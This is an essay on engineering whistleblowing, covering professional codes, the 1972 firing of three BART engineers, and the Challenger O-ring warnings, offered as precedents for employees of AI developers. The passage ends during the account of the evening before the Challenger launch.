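# Classic engineering whistleblower cases as precedents for AI employees

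## Whistleblowing and the engineer's duty to put public safety first

Whistleblowing occurs when a current or former member of an organization goes outside its normal chain of command to disclose a serious wrong or danger for which the organization is responsible. Three books on the subject came out in the United States in 1972, and the reference publisher EBSCO credits the one co-edited by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader with giving the idea new legitimacy. The philosopher Sissela Bok still called "whistleblowing" a new word in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (1980).

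Four American cases dominate what engineers are taught about whistleblowing. In 1972 the Bay Area Rapid Transit district (BART), which was building a railway around San Francisco, fired three engineers who had raised doubts about its automatic train control. In January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, feared that cold would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the rocket joints. Managers overruled them, and the next morning the shuttle Challenger broke up with seven people aboard. In 1978 the structural engineer of the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper, learned that a strong enough storm might bring it down, and crews repaired it in secret. The fourth case concerns the Ford Pinto, a small car with a vulnerable fuel tank, and a Ford memo that put a money value on deaths by fire.

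Two cases from autumn 2026 come from frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers. Their jobs had little in common with those of engineers who design trains or rocket joints. Whether those engineers can serve as a guide for AI employees therefore depends on what a precedent needs in order to apply to a different job.

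### What counts as whistleblowing

Writers on whistleblowing agree on its core meaning but differ on details such as the audience. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* gives the business ethicist John Boatright's definition, in which an insider goes outside the normal channels to an appropriate audience as a moral protest. Oxford University Press's teaching page *Whistleblowing* instead defines a whistleblower as someone who contacts a party, inside or outside the organization, without the authority to do so. Under that definition, an engineer who takes a warning past her managers to a board member has already blown the whistle, even if no outsider has heard it. It therefore helps to distinguish internal warnings, which stay within the organization, from external ones, which reach a regulator, a legislature, a professional body, a journalist or the public.

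Definitions of whistleblowing also differ on timing. *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, by Kumar and Santoro, defines it to include reports of misconduct that poses an "immediate or even potential danger to the public interest". Oxford's definition is narrower and covers only attempts to stop a serious wrong that the organization is already committing. This difference matters much more for AI staff than for an engineer reporting a cracked beam, because much of what AI staff warn about has not happened yet.

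Several things that people do in protest resemble whistleblowing, and the newspapers often run them together:

- Internal dissent stays within the chain of command. An engineer writes memo after memo urging her superiors to reject a subcontractor's work.
- Refusal to do a task withholds labor and discloses nothing. A group of engineers thinks a product unsafe and declines to work on it.
- Resignation in protest ends the job, and may or may not come with an explanation. A researcher quits over a project and keeps the reasons private.
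- An anonymous leak hides the person who makes it. An employee posts internal files to a newspaper with no name attached.

Resigning and leaking can both turn into whistleblowing. A researcher who resigns and then publicly describes the danger is a whistleblower, because former members of an organization count. A leak also counts if it exposes a serious wrong, but not if it only reveals something like product plans. Leakers may have sensible reasons to stay anonymous, and *Whistleblowing and Democratic Values* (2011) notes that where the law does not protect them, many people have come to think leaking is wiser than using official channels.

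Anonymous reporting still has drawbacks. In *Duty To Report Violation*, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered an engineer who sent an unsigned complaint about another engineer to a state licensing board. The ethics board found this acceptable as long as the licensing board had a procedure for anonymous complaints, and thought it far better than no complaint at all. But it would have preferred a signed complaint, because an accused person should normally know the accuser and because a case without a complainant is weaker.

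### From the employer's interests to the public's safety

American engineers began writing codes of ethics in the early twentieth century. The electrical engineers' institute, the AIEE, began work on its code in 1906 after a presidential address by Schuyler Wheeler on "engineering honor", and a committee of three had a draft ready the next year. One rule in the draft, which went further than anything the institute later adopted, required an operating engineer who found dangerous conditions to tell his employer, urge a remedy, and withdraw if the danger remained.

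Henry Stott, a member of the institute, attacked the rule at its convention at Niagara Falls. In the printed *Discussion on "Proposed Code of Ethics"* (1907), he called it "purely academic" and asked whether any operating engineer there would follow it. He argued that the employer might be unable to fix the defect even with all his resources, and that the engineer's duty was then to stay with the apparatus until someone could. Stott had a point, at least about engineers running power stations, whose departure might increase the danger.

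The code that the AIEE adopted in March 1912, reprinted in full in *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992), does not contain the withdrawal rule. It made protecting the client's or employer's interests the engineer's "first professional obligation". An engineer who found a dangerous defect should make every effort to remedy it and should bring it to the client's or employer's attention. The code did not direct him to report it to anyone else, and another article limited technical criticism to engineering societies and the technical press, rather than newspapers. According to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, the code stayed essentially unchanged until 1950.

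The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) followed in 1914 with six rules about clients, competitors and advertising, none of which mentions the public. Hoke (2014), the society's general counsel, explains that its members thought concern for public welfare was inherent in engineering and didn't need to be stated. She applies the old code to a hypothetical case in which a company hires an engineer to check how it disposes of manufacturing waste. The engineer finds that the company is breaking the law, and it reminds her of the confidentiality agreement she signed. She suspects that the company will do nothing and that the public may suffer, but she keeps quiet. Her silence violates the modern code, though it might have been acceptable under the 1914 code.

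Engineers were already thinking about the public before the 1970s. In 1924 the American Association of Engineers, which was meant for engineers of every kind, adopted a code whose opening article made duty to the public welfare "paramount to all other obligations". Luegenbiehl and Davis report that the code achieved little. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) also had a rule containing the word "paramount" well before the 1970s, and its ethics board applied the rule to a case that closely resembles BART.

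In one case that the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) still publishes, a manufacturer has a contract for a fully automated mass transportation system. The assembly fails its final tests. The engineer in charge reports the failure, but his superiors tell him they will ship the equipment anyway, without informing the client, to meet the contract. NSPE's ethics board held that protesting was not enough. He should exhaust every appeal within the company, tell his employer what he was about to do, and then report the danger to the client and the responsible authorities. The board put public safety above his duty of confidentiality. The opinion is undated, but it relies on Rules of Professional Conduct that were in force only from 1957 to 1964, according to NSPE's *History of the Code of Ethics for Engineers*. NSPE had therefore addressed the question years before BART fired its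 engineers.

In the 1970s, most of the large engineering societies adopted the same opening canon on public safety. Hoke (2011) attributes ASCE's change to both legal pressure and ethical concern. The Department of Justice regarded the society's ban on competing by price as a breach of antitrust law, and the society agreed to drop it and set up a committee to review the rest of the code. Vice President Spiro Agnew had resigned during an investigation of kickbacks on an engineering contract, and members wanted a stronger code. The reviewers noticed that the existing code did not mention the public welfare. The board endorsed seven new canons in principle in April 1975 and gave final approval in September 1976, although the society's own disciplinary committee complained that the new language was ambiguous and hard to enforce. The Engineers' Council for Professional Development, a joint body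 of the engineering societies, approved the same opening canon in 1977.

A profession can also invoke public safety for other purposes. NSPE defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court in 1978 by arguing that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument (NSPE, 2026), and the society deleted the ban.

### What an overruled engineer must do

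Engineers call this first canon the paramountcy clause. In NSPE's current code, it requires them to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Engineers must still serve their employers as faithful agents, but their duty to the public comes first when the two conflict.

Another rule requires engineers whose judgment is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property to notify their employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". If a client insists on plans that break engineering standards, engineers must refuse to sign them, notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. This requirement restores something close to the rule that Stott had mocked.

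Neither rule mentions the press, and Schwartz (2017), who was NSPE's general counsel, concedes in *Engineering Society Codes of Ethics* that the phrase "appropriate authorities" is vague and gives engineers no clear guidance about which agency to approach. He adds that once engineers have reported to the right authority, the profession generally regards their obligation as fulfilled, even if the authority does nothing.

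Other parts of the same code require confidentiality. Engineers may not reveal information without the employer's consent, except where the law or the code authorizes or requires it, and a separate article on confidential business affairs and technical processes has no such exception. NSPE's board has resolved the conflict in favor of safety. In a 1989 case, a client selling an occupied sixty-year-old apartment building hired an engineer to examine its structure under a promise of confidentiality. The engineer found the structure sound, but the client told him that the electrical and mechanical systems violated building codes. He realized that the violations could injure the occupants, but he only mentioned them briefly in his report and told no one else. The board found his silence unethical.

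### Who is bound

How strongly this duty binds engineers depends first on whether they hold a licence. American states introduced licensing one by one, from Wyoming in 1907 to Montana in 1947, according to Decatur Professional Development (2025), a training company. Licensed engineers sign and seal plans under state law, and those who break the rules on sealing can lose the right to practice.

Most engineers, however, have no licence to lose, because the "industrial exemption" lets a company's engineers work on its own products without one. The exemption covers rockets and cars but not skyscrapers. Walter Elden, a retired electrical engineer, describes its origin in *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism*, a memoir on the engineering history wiki ETHW. Companies argued that the corporation would be liable for design errors anyway. Elden thinks the exemption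 freed industrial engineers from any code with legal force, and he blames business interests inside the early AIEE. He is a campaigner and his history is one-sided, but the gap he describes is real.

That leaves the societies, which engineers join by choice. Luegenbiehl and Davis observed in 1992 that the societies generally did not enforce their codes, and that a member who broke one was unlikely to be expelled or even formally censured. The most likely penalty was the bad opinion of colleagues who knew about the violation.

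The societies have also not reliably supported members who obey the duty to put public safety first. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the AIEE's successor, filed a court brief in the BART engineers' case in 1975 and set up a committee in 1978 that could both discipline members and support those whose jobs were at risk over ethics. For a time it also ran an ethics hotline. *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice* (Elden, 2015) traces how IEEE closed the hotline and the other support programs from 1998 on, and quotes the sentence its board approved in 2005 to keep the committee out of "employee-employer disputes". Elden guesses that board members may have become reluctant to quarrel with employers because, in each of the three big cases that IEEE had supported, the employer had already fired the engineer by the time IEEE stepped in.

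AI staff are less bound by professional rules than any of these engineers were. No American state requires a licence to train or test an AI model. The closest equivalent to an engineering code comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society of computer scientists, which adopted the current version in 2018. The code requires members to treat the public good as the central concern of their work and to report signs of risk in the systems they build. It adds that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders fail to act, but cautions that careless reporting can itself do harm. However, AI researchers need not belong to the ACM, and expulsion would not stop anyone from working.

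Company policy binds AI employees more firmly than professional codes do. It includes the confidentiality terms in their contracts, the internal channels for raising concerns, and any safety commitments the developer has published. An employer can fire someone for breaking its rules, though the law limits this unevenly. It can also rewrite those rules, which it could not do with the canons of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE).

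### Carrying a case from one job to another

NSPE's board works by precedent, and its opinions suggest what a precedent has to contain. In 1961 it decided that engineers had no ethical grounds to challenge the redesign of a commercial product, because nobody's safety was at stake and the decision belonged to management. In 1965 it held that engineers who believed a product was unsafe could rightly refuse to work on it, even if they would probably lose their jobs. Case 82-5 matched neither. An engineer at a defense contractor had complained for months that a subcontractor's work wasted public money, and his managers had put him on probation. The board decided that he had an ethical right to go on protesting or to report the matter, as "a matter of personal conscience", but no duty to do so.

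In all three cases the board asked whether the public was in danger, regardless of the product or industry, so it could later apply the code to new fields. For example, NSPE's discussion of driverless vehicles refers back to Case 96-4, about a software company engineer who was helping to design programs for nuclear, air-quality and water-quality facilities.

The person in each of these cases was an engineer, though, and answered to the same code. A precedent for AI researchers can't rely on that code. The feature that decided the old case must also be present in the new one, and the obligation must not depend on membership of a profession. Some authority must be able to receive the warning and judge it. The account of the old case must also be true, which rules out lessons based on events that never happened at Ford or in New York. The evidence can differ too. Thiokol's engineers could point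 to O-rings that had eroded on earlier flights, most severely on the coldest launch before Challenger, while some AI staff warn of speculative risks, whose probability nobody can estimate from measured failures of the same kind of system.

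## BART: three engineers fired in 1972 over automatic train control

California's legislature created the Bay Area Rapid Transit District in 1957 to build a fast electric railway joining San Francisco to the cities and suburbs across its bay. Twelve appointed directors governed the district, and a general manager, B. R. Stokes, ran it. BART employed some engineers but left the direction of the project to PBTB, a consortium of the engineering firms Parsons Brinckerhoff, Tudor and Bechtel. According to Roberts's *BART History*, which the district's information office issued in 1976, BART's planners thought that borrowing specialists from these firms would cost less than building up a large staff.

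In 1967 Westinghouse Electric won the contract for the automatic train control with a bid of $26.1 million, $3 million below the next one. BART was legally required to choose the lowest bidder. PBTB was to check Westinghouse's work. Many of the three engineers' later complaints stemmed from this arrangement, because they thought PBTB was checking badly and BART had nobody in a position to notice.

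### How the trains were meant to run

BART wanted trains that ran at up to 80 miles an hour, with computers and trackside electronics controlling their speed, stops and spacing. An attendant rode in the front cab and could stop the train in an emergency or drive it by hand at 25 miles an hour. PBTB wanted to give the attendant little information beyond what those tasks required. In IEEE Spectrum's *Fixing BART* (1975), a Westinghouse vice president recalled that PBTB thought an attendant with more information would tend to fall back on manual driving. Westinghouse disagreed and asked several times for more signals in the cab.

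The system divided the track into blocks between 46 and 336 meters long. A low-voltage signal ran through the rails of each block. When a train entered, its wheels and axles connected the two rails and short-circuited the signal, and the equipment registered the block as occupied. The equipment then sent any train behind a speed command low enough to keep it a safe braking distance away. Electronics on that train adjusted its speed to match.

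This arrangement is dangerous if the equipment fails to detect a train, since it may then let the next train run into it. Dirt on the wheels can cause this failure because it insulates them electrically. Another danger is a train running faster than its commanded speed. Engineers guard against such faults with fail-safe design, in which a broken part leaves the system in a safe condition, usually with the train stopped. PBTB's specification required fail-safe design for some functions, but not for the train doors or the programmed stops at stations.

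The specification also assumed that a train could slow by 3 miles an hour every second. Westinghouse pointed out that the figure might be only 2.2 on slippery track. A train braking at a constant rate from 80 miles an hour needs about 480 meters to stop at the assumed rate and about 650 meters at the lower one, so trains spaced for dry rails could be too close together when the rails were wet.

### What the engineers thought was wrong

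Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, had worked in BART's maintenance section since 1966 and spent ten months with the Westinghouse group developing the control computers. He came back with grave doubts. In 1973, Unger, an engineer who sided firmly with the three engineers, reconstructed what followed in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, using more than forty letters, memos, reports and newspaper articles. He could not interview the participants, so a few details remain uncertain.

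Hjortsvang's main complaint was that BART had no systems engineering group to make sure that the control equipment, the motors and everything else would work together. BART relied on PBTB for this, and he thought PBTB wasn't set up to do it either. He told his superiors so in conversation and in five memos, the earliest from April 1969. In one memo, he predicted that once the whole system was running, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average, or about five times in an eighteen-hour day.

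Max Blankenzee, a younger programmer analyst, joined Hjortsvang's work in 1971 and wrote critical memos of his own. His superiors gave him vague spoken replies and warned him not to become a "troublemaker". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in the construction section, monitored the contractors who installed and tested the control and communications equipment. He thought BART and PBTB were supervising this work unprofessionally and that BART's publicly announced opening dates were plainly unrealistic. His managers didn't respond either.

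Not all of these complaints were about safety. If the design is fail-safe, a train that stops because its electronics have failed only inconveniences passengers. But a dangerous fault can get through if testing is poor or if nobody is responsible for how the parts fit together. The engineers mostly warned that BART had no reliable way to tell whether its system was safe.

### From the memos to the board

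In November 1971 the three engineers decided to go over their managers' heads. An unsigned memo titled "BART System Engineering", which Unger attributes to Hjortsvang, made the case for better oversight. The engineers confidentially approached Daniel Helix, a member of the board of directors, and gave him written material. Helix conferred with two other directors and sent a report on the subject to the whole board and to BART's top managers.

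Then Helix gave the story to the press, which the engineers had not wanted. Friedlander, who covered BART for IEEE Spectrum, reported Hjortsvang's explanation that they had approached Helix in a last-ditch attempt to get management's attention, and that the worst thing Helix could do for their proposals was to "go public". Months earlier, Bruder had turned away a *Contra Costa Times* reporter who tried to draw him out. The engineers had gone outside the chain of command but kept their warning inside the organization, and a director made it public.

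Bruder, a licensed engineer and member of the California Society of Professional Engineers, made one outside contact of his own. On February 23, 1972, just before the board was due to discuss the matter in public, he telephoned the society's president, William Jones, and asked for support.

At the public meeting a day or two later, consulting engineer Edward Burfine presented the criticisms of the train control. Unger could not establish whether Helix or the engineers had hired him. Representatives of PBTB and Westinghouse defended the companies' work, and the board backed BART's management by ten votes to two, or eight to two according to one source.

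Management then tried to find out who had talked to Helix. The engineers falsely denied that they had. Management identified them within about a week, and on March 2 or 3 it told each to resign or be fired. All three refused to resign, and BART fired them without giving written reasons.

### Management's side

BART never explained the dismissals publicly. It ignored the engineers' requests for a hearing and written charges. When Unger wrote to three of the managers involved, the only one who replied declined to comment because of pending legal action. According to Hjortsvang, Stokes accused all three engineers of disloyalty.

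*Divided Loyalties* (1980), a book-length study by Robert Anderson, Robert Perrucci, Dan Schendel and Leon Trachtman, presents the managers' side more fully than most textbooks do. Unger writes in the encyclopedia article *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* that the book mainly presents the managers' point of view. Unger's own accounts favor the engineers just as strongly, and the managers had a better case than their silence suggests.

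In the winter of 1971 the railway was unfinished, and faults in an unfinished system are normal. Hardly any of the control equipment could be bought off the shelf. Westinghouse described circuit errors in the first test car, a lack of coordination between subcontractors, and gophers that ate the insulation on trackside cables until the contractor buried the cables in concrete-filled trenches. A nine-week strike at Rohr Industries, which was building the cars, had badly delayed deliveries. No BART train had yet carried a paying passenger, so a manager could honestly believe there was time to fix these problems.

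The managers could also say that checking Westinghouse's design was somebody else's job. PBTB had to approve the preliminary and final designs, and it sent the fail-safe proposals to the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organization, for an outside opinion. Hjortsvang and Blankenzee worked in maintenance and Bruder in construction. To Stokes, they may have looked like three employees who disliked how the district had organized the project, lost the argument with their superiors, and took it to a politician.

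The false denial is harder to defend. Unger thought the three had kept to NSPE's code, which told engineers to notify the proper authority of dangers to the public. But they also hid what they were doing and then lied about it, and an employer can reasonably want to dismiss people who do that, whatever it thinks of their warning. Still, their managers had already told at least one of them to stop making trouble, and BART fired them after learning their names, which suggests they had good reason to hide.

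The board's vote is weaker evidence against the engineers than it seems. The directors held a public hearing with speakers on both sides, but the experts who reassured them came from PBTB and Westinghouse, which were defending their own work. No independent party had examined the engineers' claims before the vote.

### Fremont, October 2, 1972

BART opened its first line, between Oakland and Fremont, on September 11, 1972. Three weeks later, a two-car train came too fast into Fremont station, at the end of the line. It ran through a sand barrier beyond the platform and stopped on a dirt slope.

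Accounts differ on the cause and the injuries. IEEE Spectrum and Roberts blame a crystal oscillator, a small component in the train's electronics, and IEEE Spectrum adds that it caused the wrong speed command. Unger's encyclopedia article traces the corrupted command to a short circuit in a transistor and says the train accelerated when it should have slowed. Unger reports a few injuries and no deaths. A history by BART's information office mentions a few bruised passengers, but a chronology the office issued the same month lists no injuries.

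The evening before the accident, the faulty car was running as part of a train for the first time, and its attendant reported to the control tower at Hayward that it "was running too fast". The tower had no procedure for passing on such reports promptly, so nobody took the car out of service, and the next morning BART coupled it into another train. According to Westinghouse, the car had also gone into service without its acceptance test, at a time when BART was pushing to get more cars running. Westinghouse had an interest in stressing this, because it was then denying responsibility for the accident.

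Unger wrote that the accident decisively confirmed the engineers' concerns. It did bear out Bruder's concerns. If Westinghouse was right, an untested car was carrying passengers on a line that had opened in a hurry, the kind of thing he had been warning about. Even BART's acting general manager and its director of engineering later said that the system had too little shakedown time before opening and the staff too little training. The failure to relay the attendant's report fits Hjortsvang's picture of an organization in which nobody was responsible for the whole, although that was a failure of operations and he had mostly criticized development.

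A single accident cannot establish a failure rate, so this one could not confirm Hjortsvang's forecast of a failure every three and a half hours. It was also not evidence that the system could lose track of a train, because the fault was in the car's speed control. The three engineers had predicted the conditions in which such an accident becomes likely, but not the accident itself, and nothing in Unger's account suggests that any of them had singled out the oscillator.

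### What the official reviews found

The reviews that followed are better evidence than the accident, because they looked at the whole system. The first came from A. Alan Post, the state's legislative analyst, in November 1972. It found several instances of mismanagement and, according to Friedlander's *Bigger bugs in Bart?*, concluded that the train control was not completely safe.

The press then reported that Battelle had completed a detailed safety analysis in 1971, before the engineers lost their jobs, and alleged that BART's management was suppressing it. Battelle had identified potentially unsafe conditions that could arise if several circuits in the train detection system failed at once. Whether or not management suppressed it, the analysis shows that the three engineers were not the only people with doubts about the system.

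The State Senate also appointed a panel of three experienced engineers, who reported at the end of January 1973 that the engineering of the train control was substandard. One of them, Bernard Oliver, a former president of the IEEE, wrote to a Westinghouse vice president that the design "did not enjoy the attention of your top people".

In its own tests, BART found that the detection equipment sometimes failed to register cars standing on the line without power. This was the most worrying fault, because the system could send the next train into the back of one that had broken down.

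BART fitted a second oscillator to every control car, so that one failed crystal could not cause another accident like the one at Fremont. It also added scrubbers to scrape insulating dirt off the wheels, though Oliver and Westinghouse disagreed about whether the scrubbers touched the wheels. The largest change was a $1.3 million backup system for train detection. Once the equipment had registered a train in a block, the backup kept that block locked as occupied until the equipment detected the train in the next one. A momentary loss of detection could no longer make the system treat an occupied block as empty.

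Westinghouse maintained that the backup was unnecessary. Oliver was not a neutral critic, since he was vice president for research at Hewlett-Packard, which designed the backup. But engineers at the state's Public Utilities Commission, BART and BART's consultants also agreed that a backup would be desirable once trains ran less than five minutes apart.

In November 1974, after Stokes had resigned, BART sued PBTB, Westinghouse, Rohr and another supplier for $237.8 million, alleging that faulty design and manufacture had cost it revenue. The three engineers it had fired less than three years earlier had made similar criticisms of its contractors' work.

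### Engineers against engineers

The engineers' strongest early support came from the California Society of Professional Engineers, but it did not last. After Bruder's call, Jones asked the society's Diablo chapter, to which Bruder belonged, to look into his claims. Two members, Roy Anderson and Gilbert Verdugo, studied the claims and found them essentially right. After the firings, Jones tried to reach Stokes and failed, but he did speak to BART's chief engineer, who was surprised by the society's interest.

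In June 1972 the society sent the State Senate Roy Anderson's report "The BART Inquiry", which became the starting point for Post's investigation. The Diablo chapter circulated a petition calling on the legislature to investigate BART. Neither the petition nor Post's report mentioned the three engineers. The society considered going to court for them but never did.

That November some of the society's officers, including Jones, charged the Diablo chapter with unethical conduct, although Jones had earlier said he was convinced that the three had acted in the public interest. The officers relied on a rule in the code of ethics against criticizing other engineers. Such a rule has a legitimate use, since it discourages engineers from running down competitors to win their clients. Applied to BART, it would have forbidden engineers to say in public that a railway was unsafe if other engineers had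 designed it.

The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter for its efforts to protect the public. By the end of 1972, though, the society had largely dropped out of the affair. Unger thinks members who worked for the firms in PBTB had pressured it. He does not present this as established, but it is plausible because Bechtel and its partners employed many engineers.

### The lawsuit, the IEEE brief and the award

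The three engineers sued BART for $885,000 ($875,000 in some retellings), alleging breach of contract and violation of their constitutional rights. Blankenzee also alleged that BART officials had several times discouraged other employers from hiring him by calling him a troublemaker.

Unger's article about the three engineers appeared in September 1973 in the newsletter of an IEEE committee on the social implications of technology. The following March the committee asked the IEEE's board to step in, and the board commissioned a brief to the court from Frank Cummings, a lawyer who advised the institute, and Jill Cummings. In the brief, filed on January 9, 1975, the IEEE took no position on the facts of the dispute but asked the court to find that every engineer's employment contract includes an unwritten promise to protect public safety. An employer that fired an engineer for honestly trying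 to keep that promise would then be breaking the contract.

The argument was clever because it answered BART's charge that the engineers had been disloyal. Under the brief's theory, an engineer who protected the public would be doing part of the job he was hired to do. No court ruled on the argument in this case, because BART offered to settle shortly after the IEEE filed the brief, and the engineers accepted. They were short of money, they could not be sure of winning, and their lie to management would have hurt them at trial.

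Unger reports that the three settled for a total of $75,000, about a twelfth of what they had sued for. An account from IEICE, a Japanese engineering society, gives the figure as $75,000 each. Unger's figure is more likely to be right because he followed the case closely, though he too gives it only as reported. Lawyers used the brief's ideas in later cases, and California law now protects people who report misconduct at BART, according to the BART Office of the Inspector General's *Whistleblower Protection*.

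In 1978 the IEEE committee gave Hjortsvang, Blankenzee and Bruder its first award for outstanding service in the public interest, with a certificate and $750 each. They had needed between one and two years to re-establish their careers. They later said they could not have justified doing anything else.

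## Challenger: the O-ring warnings of 1985 and 1986

Unlike BART's engineers, who went over their managers' heads to a director, the engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster maker in Utah, warned their own managers and the company's customer, the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA). On the evening before Challenger's launch, their managers at first took their side, then changed their minds. On January 28, 1986, the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

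President Reagan appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by William Rogers, a former Secretary of State. It questioned the main participants and collected their memos, so the argument about the boosters is unusually easy to follow, almost minute by minute for the evening before the launch.

### How the joint worked

Thiokol built each shuttle's two boosters in segments and sent them by rail to the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Crews there stacked four segments to make each booster, which left three "field joints" between them. At each field joint, a steel tongue on the rim of the upper segment (the tang) fitted into a groove on the rim of the lower one (the clevis). According to the Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials*, 177 steel pins held each joint together, and the joint had to contain gas at 5,800°F.

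Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint, with the secondary behind the primary as a backup. Putty shielded them from the burning fuel. Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to seal the joint by pushing the primary O-ring across its groove and jamming it into the gap between tang and clevis.

Thiokol also expected the pressure to close the gap, but the pressure opened it. NASA's *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter from a history of the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, explains why. The joint was thicker and stiffer than the walls on either side, so when the motor ignited, the walls bulged outward and bent the tang and clevis apart. Engineers discovered this effect, which they called joint rotation, in 1977, when they filled a motor case with water at one and a half times its working pressure and the joint opened by up to 0.052 inches.

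The O-rings therefore had a fraction of a second to seal a widening gap. In August 1985 Thiokol's Brian Russell told Marshall that the secondary O-ring would seal if it was needed within 170 milliseconds of ignition, but that the chances fell between 170 and 330 milliseconds and were slight after that. The routine leak check made it harder to seal in time. It forced air between the two O-rings, which pushed the primary one to the wrong side of its groove, so at ignition it had to move back across before it could seal.

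Cold thickened the grease and hardened the rubber, which made the rubber slower to spring back into shape. In early 1985 Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart at roughly the speed at which the joint opened. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. The backup O-ring could not be relied on even at 75°F, because 2.4 seconds was much longer than the joint had to seal. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal experts, later compared using a cold O-ring to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack.

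### How damage became normal

Engineers at Marshall, which supervised Thiokol's work, disliked the joint from the start. Leon Ray wrote in 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", and a 1979 memo he drafted for his superior called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". Thiokol replied that the joint had leaked only after repeated pressure cycles far harsher than those in a flight. Full-scale test firings showed no leaks, and Marshall's managers accepted the design.

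The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with a primary O-ring that hot gas had eroded by 0.053 inches. The O-rings were not designed to touch hot gas. *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the Rogers Commission's 1986 report, describes how Thiokol and NASA responded by working out how much damage they could tolerate. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that an O-ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed, which left a margin of about 5 percent. Later tests raised the tolerable figure to 0.125 inches.

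In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the secondary O-ring might not work once the joint had rotated. It reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that one failure, with no backup, could destroy the shuttle. NASA then waived its requirement for a backup, but managers at both organizations kept citing the secondary O-ring as a reason to fly.

In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest of any flight until then. Soot got past the primary O-rings in two field joints, a fault called blow-by, and for the first time heat marked a secondary O-ring. Boisjoly found the grease between the rings black as coal along an 80-degree arc of one joint and a 110-degree arc of the other. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made blow-by more likely, but concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Its analysis was 18 pages long when it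 reached one of Marshall's reviews, but NASA's top-level review received only a single chart that didn't cover temperature.

A flight that April produced worse damage in a nozzle joint, a different kind of joint at the bottom of the booster. The primary O-ring never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which should have grounded the shuttle until someone resolved the problem. He then waived it for six flights in a row. NASA's senior shuttle managers did not know that the constraint existed.

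The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). An organization encounters something unexpected, studies it, decides it is acceptable, and from then on treats it as normal. A slightly worse case then looks like a small step from the last one. Vaughan thought that managers had largely followed NASA's rules, which made the process very hard to notice, and she rejected the idea that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was harsher. He compared the decisions to Russian roulette, in which a player who survives one round believes the next is safer.

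NASA's own history of Marshall is closer to Vaughan's view. It argues that the commission oversimplified, because the managers had studied the joint, honestly concluded that it was safe, and reported this to their superiors. Mulloy blamed the nozzle joint's problem on a leak check at too low a pressure, which had let putty hide a faulty seal, and the field joints already had a stronger check. But the stronger check blew holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas came through those holes. Witnesses from Thiokol and NASA told the commission that they had known this. The managers' belief was probably sincere, but by the summer of 1985 it depended on a calculation that had just failed badly.

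### Boisjoly's memo and the seal task force

On July 31, 1985, Boisjoly sent a memo, countersigned by his immediate manager, to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering. Boisjoly wrote that the company had been flying without fear of failure while it looked for a better design, but that the nozzle damage had changed that. He warned that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order - loss of human life". Thiokol had set up an informal team twelve days earlier, but he described it as "essentially nonexistent" and asked for an official one whose members would work on nothing else.

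On August 19, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history of O-ring erosion. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint the most critical problem, but recommended that flights continue. Lund announced a task force the next day.

The task force had five full-time members, including Boisjoly. Arnold Thompson, who supervised structural design, proposed thicker shims and a slightly larger O-ring as a quick improvement. In the example he worked out, they would nearly double the squeeze on the rubber. He admitted that fitting them would take a lot of work. Thiokol did not adopt the larger ring. Thompson later explained that it would have overfilled some other joints when they heated up during manufacture, and that some people feared workers would confuse two rings of nearly the same size.

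On October 1 Robert Ebeling, who managed the final assembly of the motors, began a report with the word "HELP!" He wrote that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the work and that other departments were delaying it "by every possible means". Three days later Boisjoly complained that even NASA thought Thiokol was blocking its own team. By December Ebeling believed that the company should stop shipping motors. He said so to other members of the task force but, he later testified, "not to the right people".

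That same month Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the task force had not solved it. Russell drafted the request, and Allan McDonald, who directed the motor project and would soon argue against the launch, forwarded it. When Rogers asked why he had wanted to close an unsolved problem, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's system listed the problem as closed on January 23, 1986, five days before Challenger flew. Mulloy said the closure was a clerical error.

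### The evening of January 27

High winds stopped a launch attempt on January 27, and NASA rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight and about 26°F at launch. Ebeling called a meeting of Thiokol's engineers in Utah and then telephoned McDonald, the company's senior representative in Florida. McDonald asked the engineers to prepare charts and recommend a minimum launch temperature. He wanted it to be an engineering decision, not a management one.

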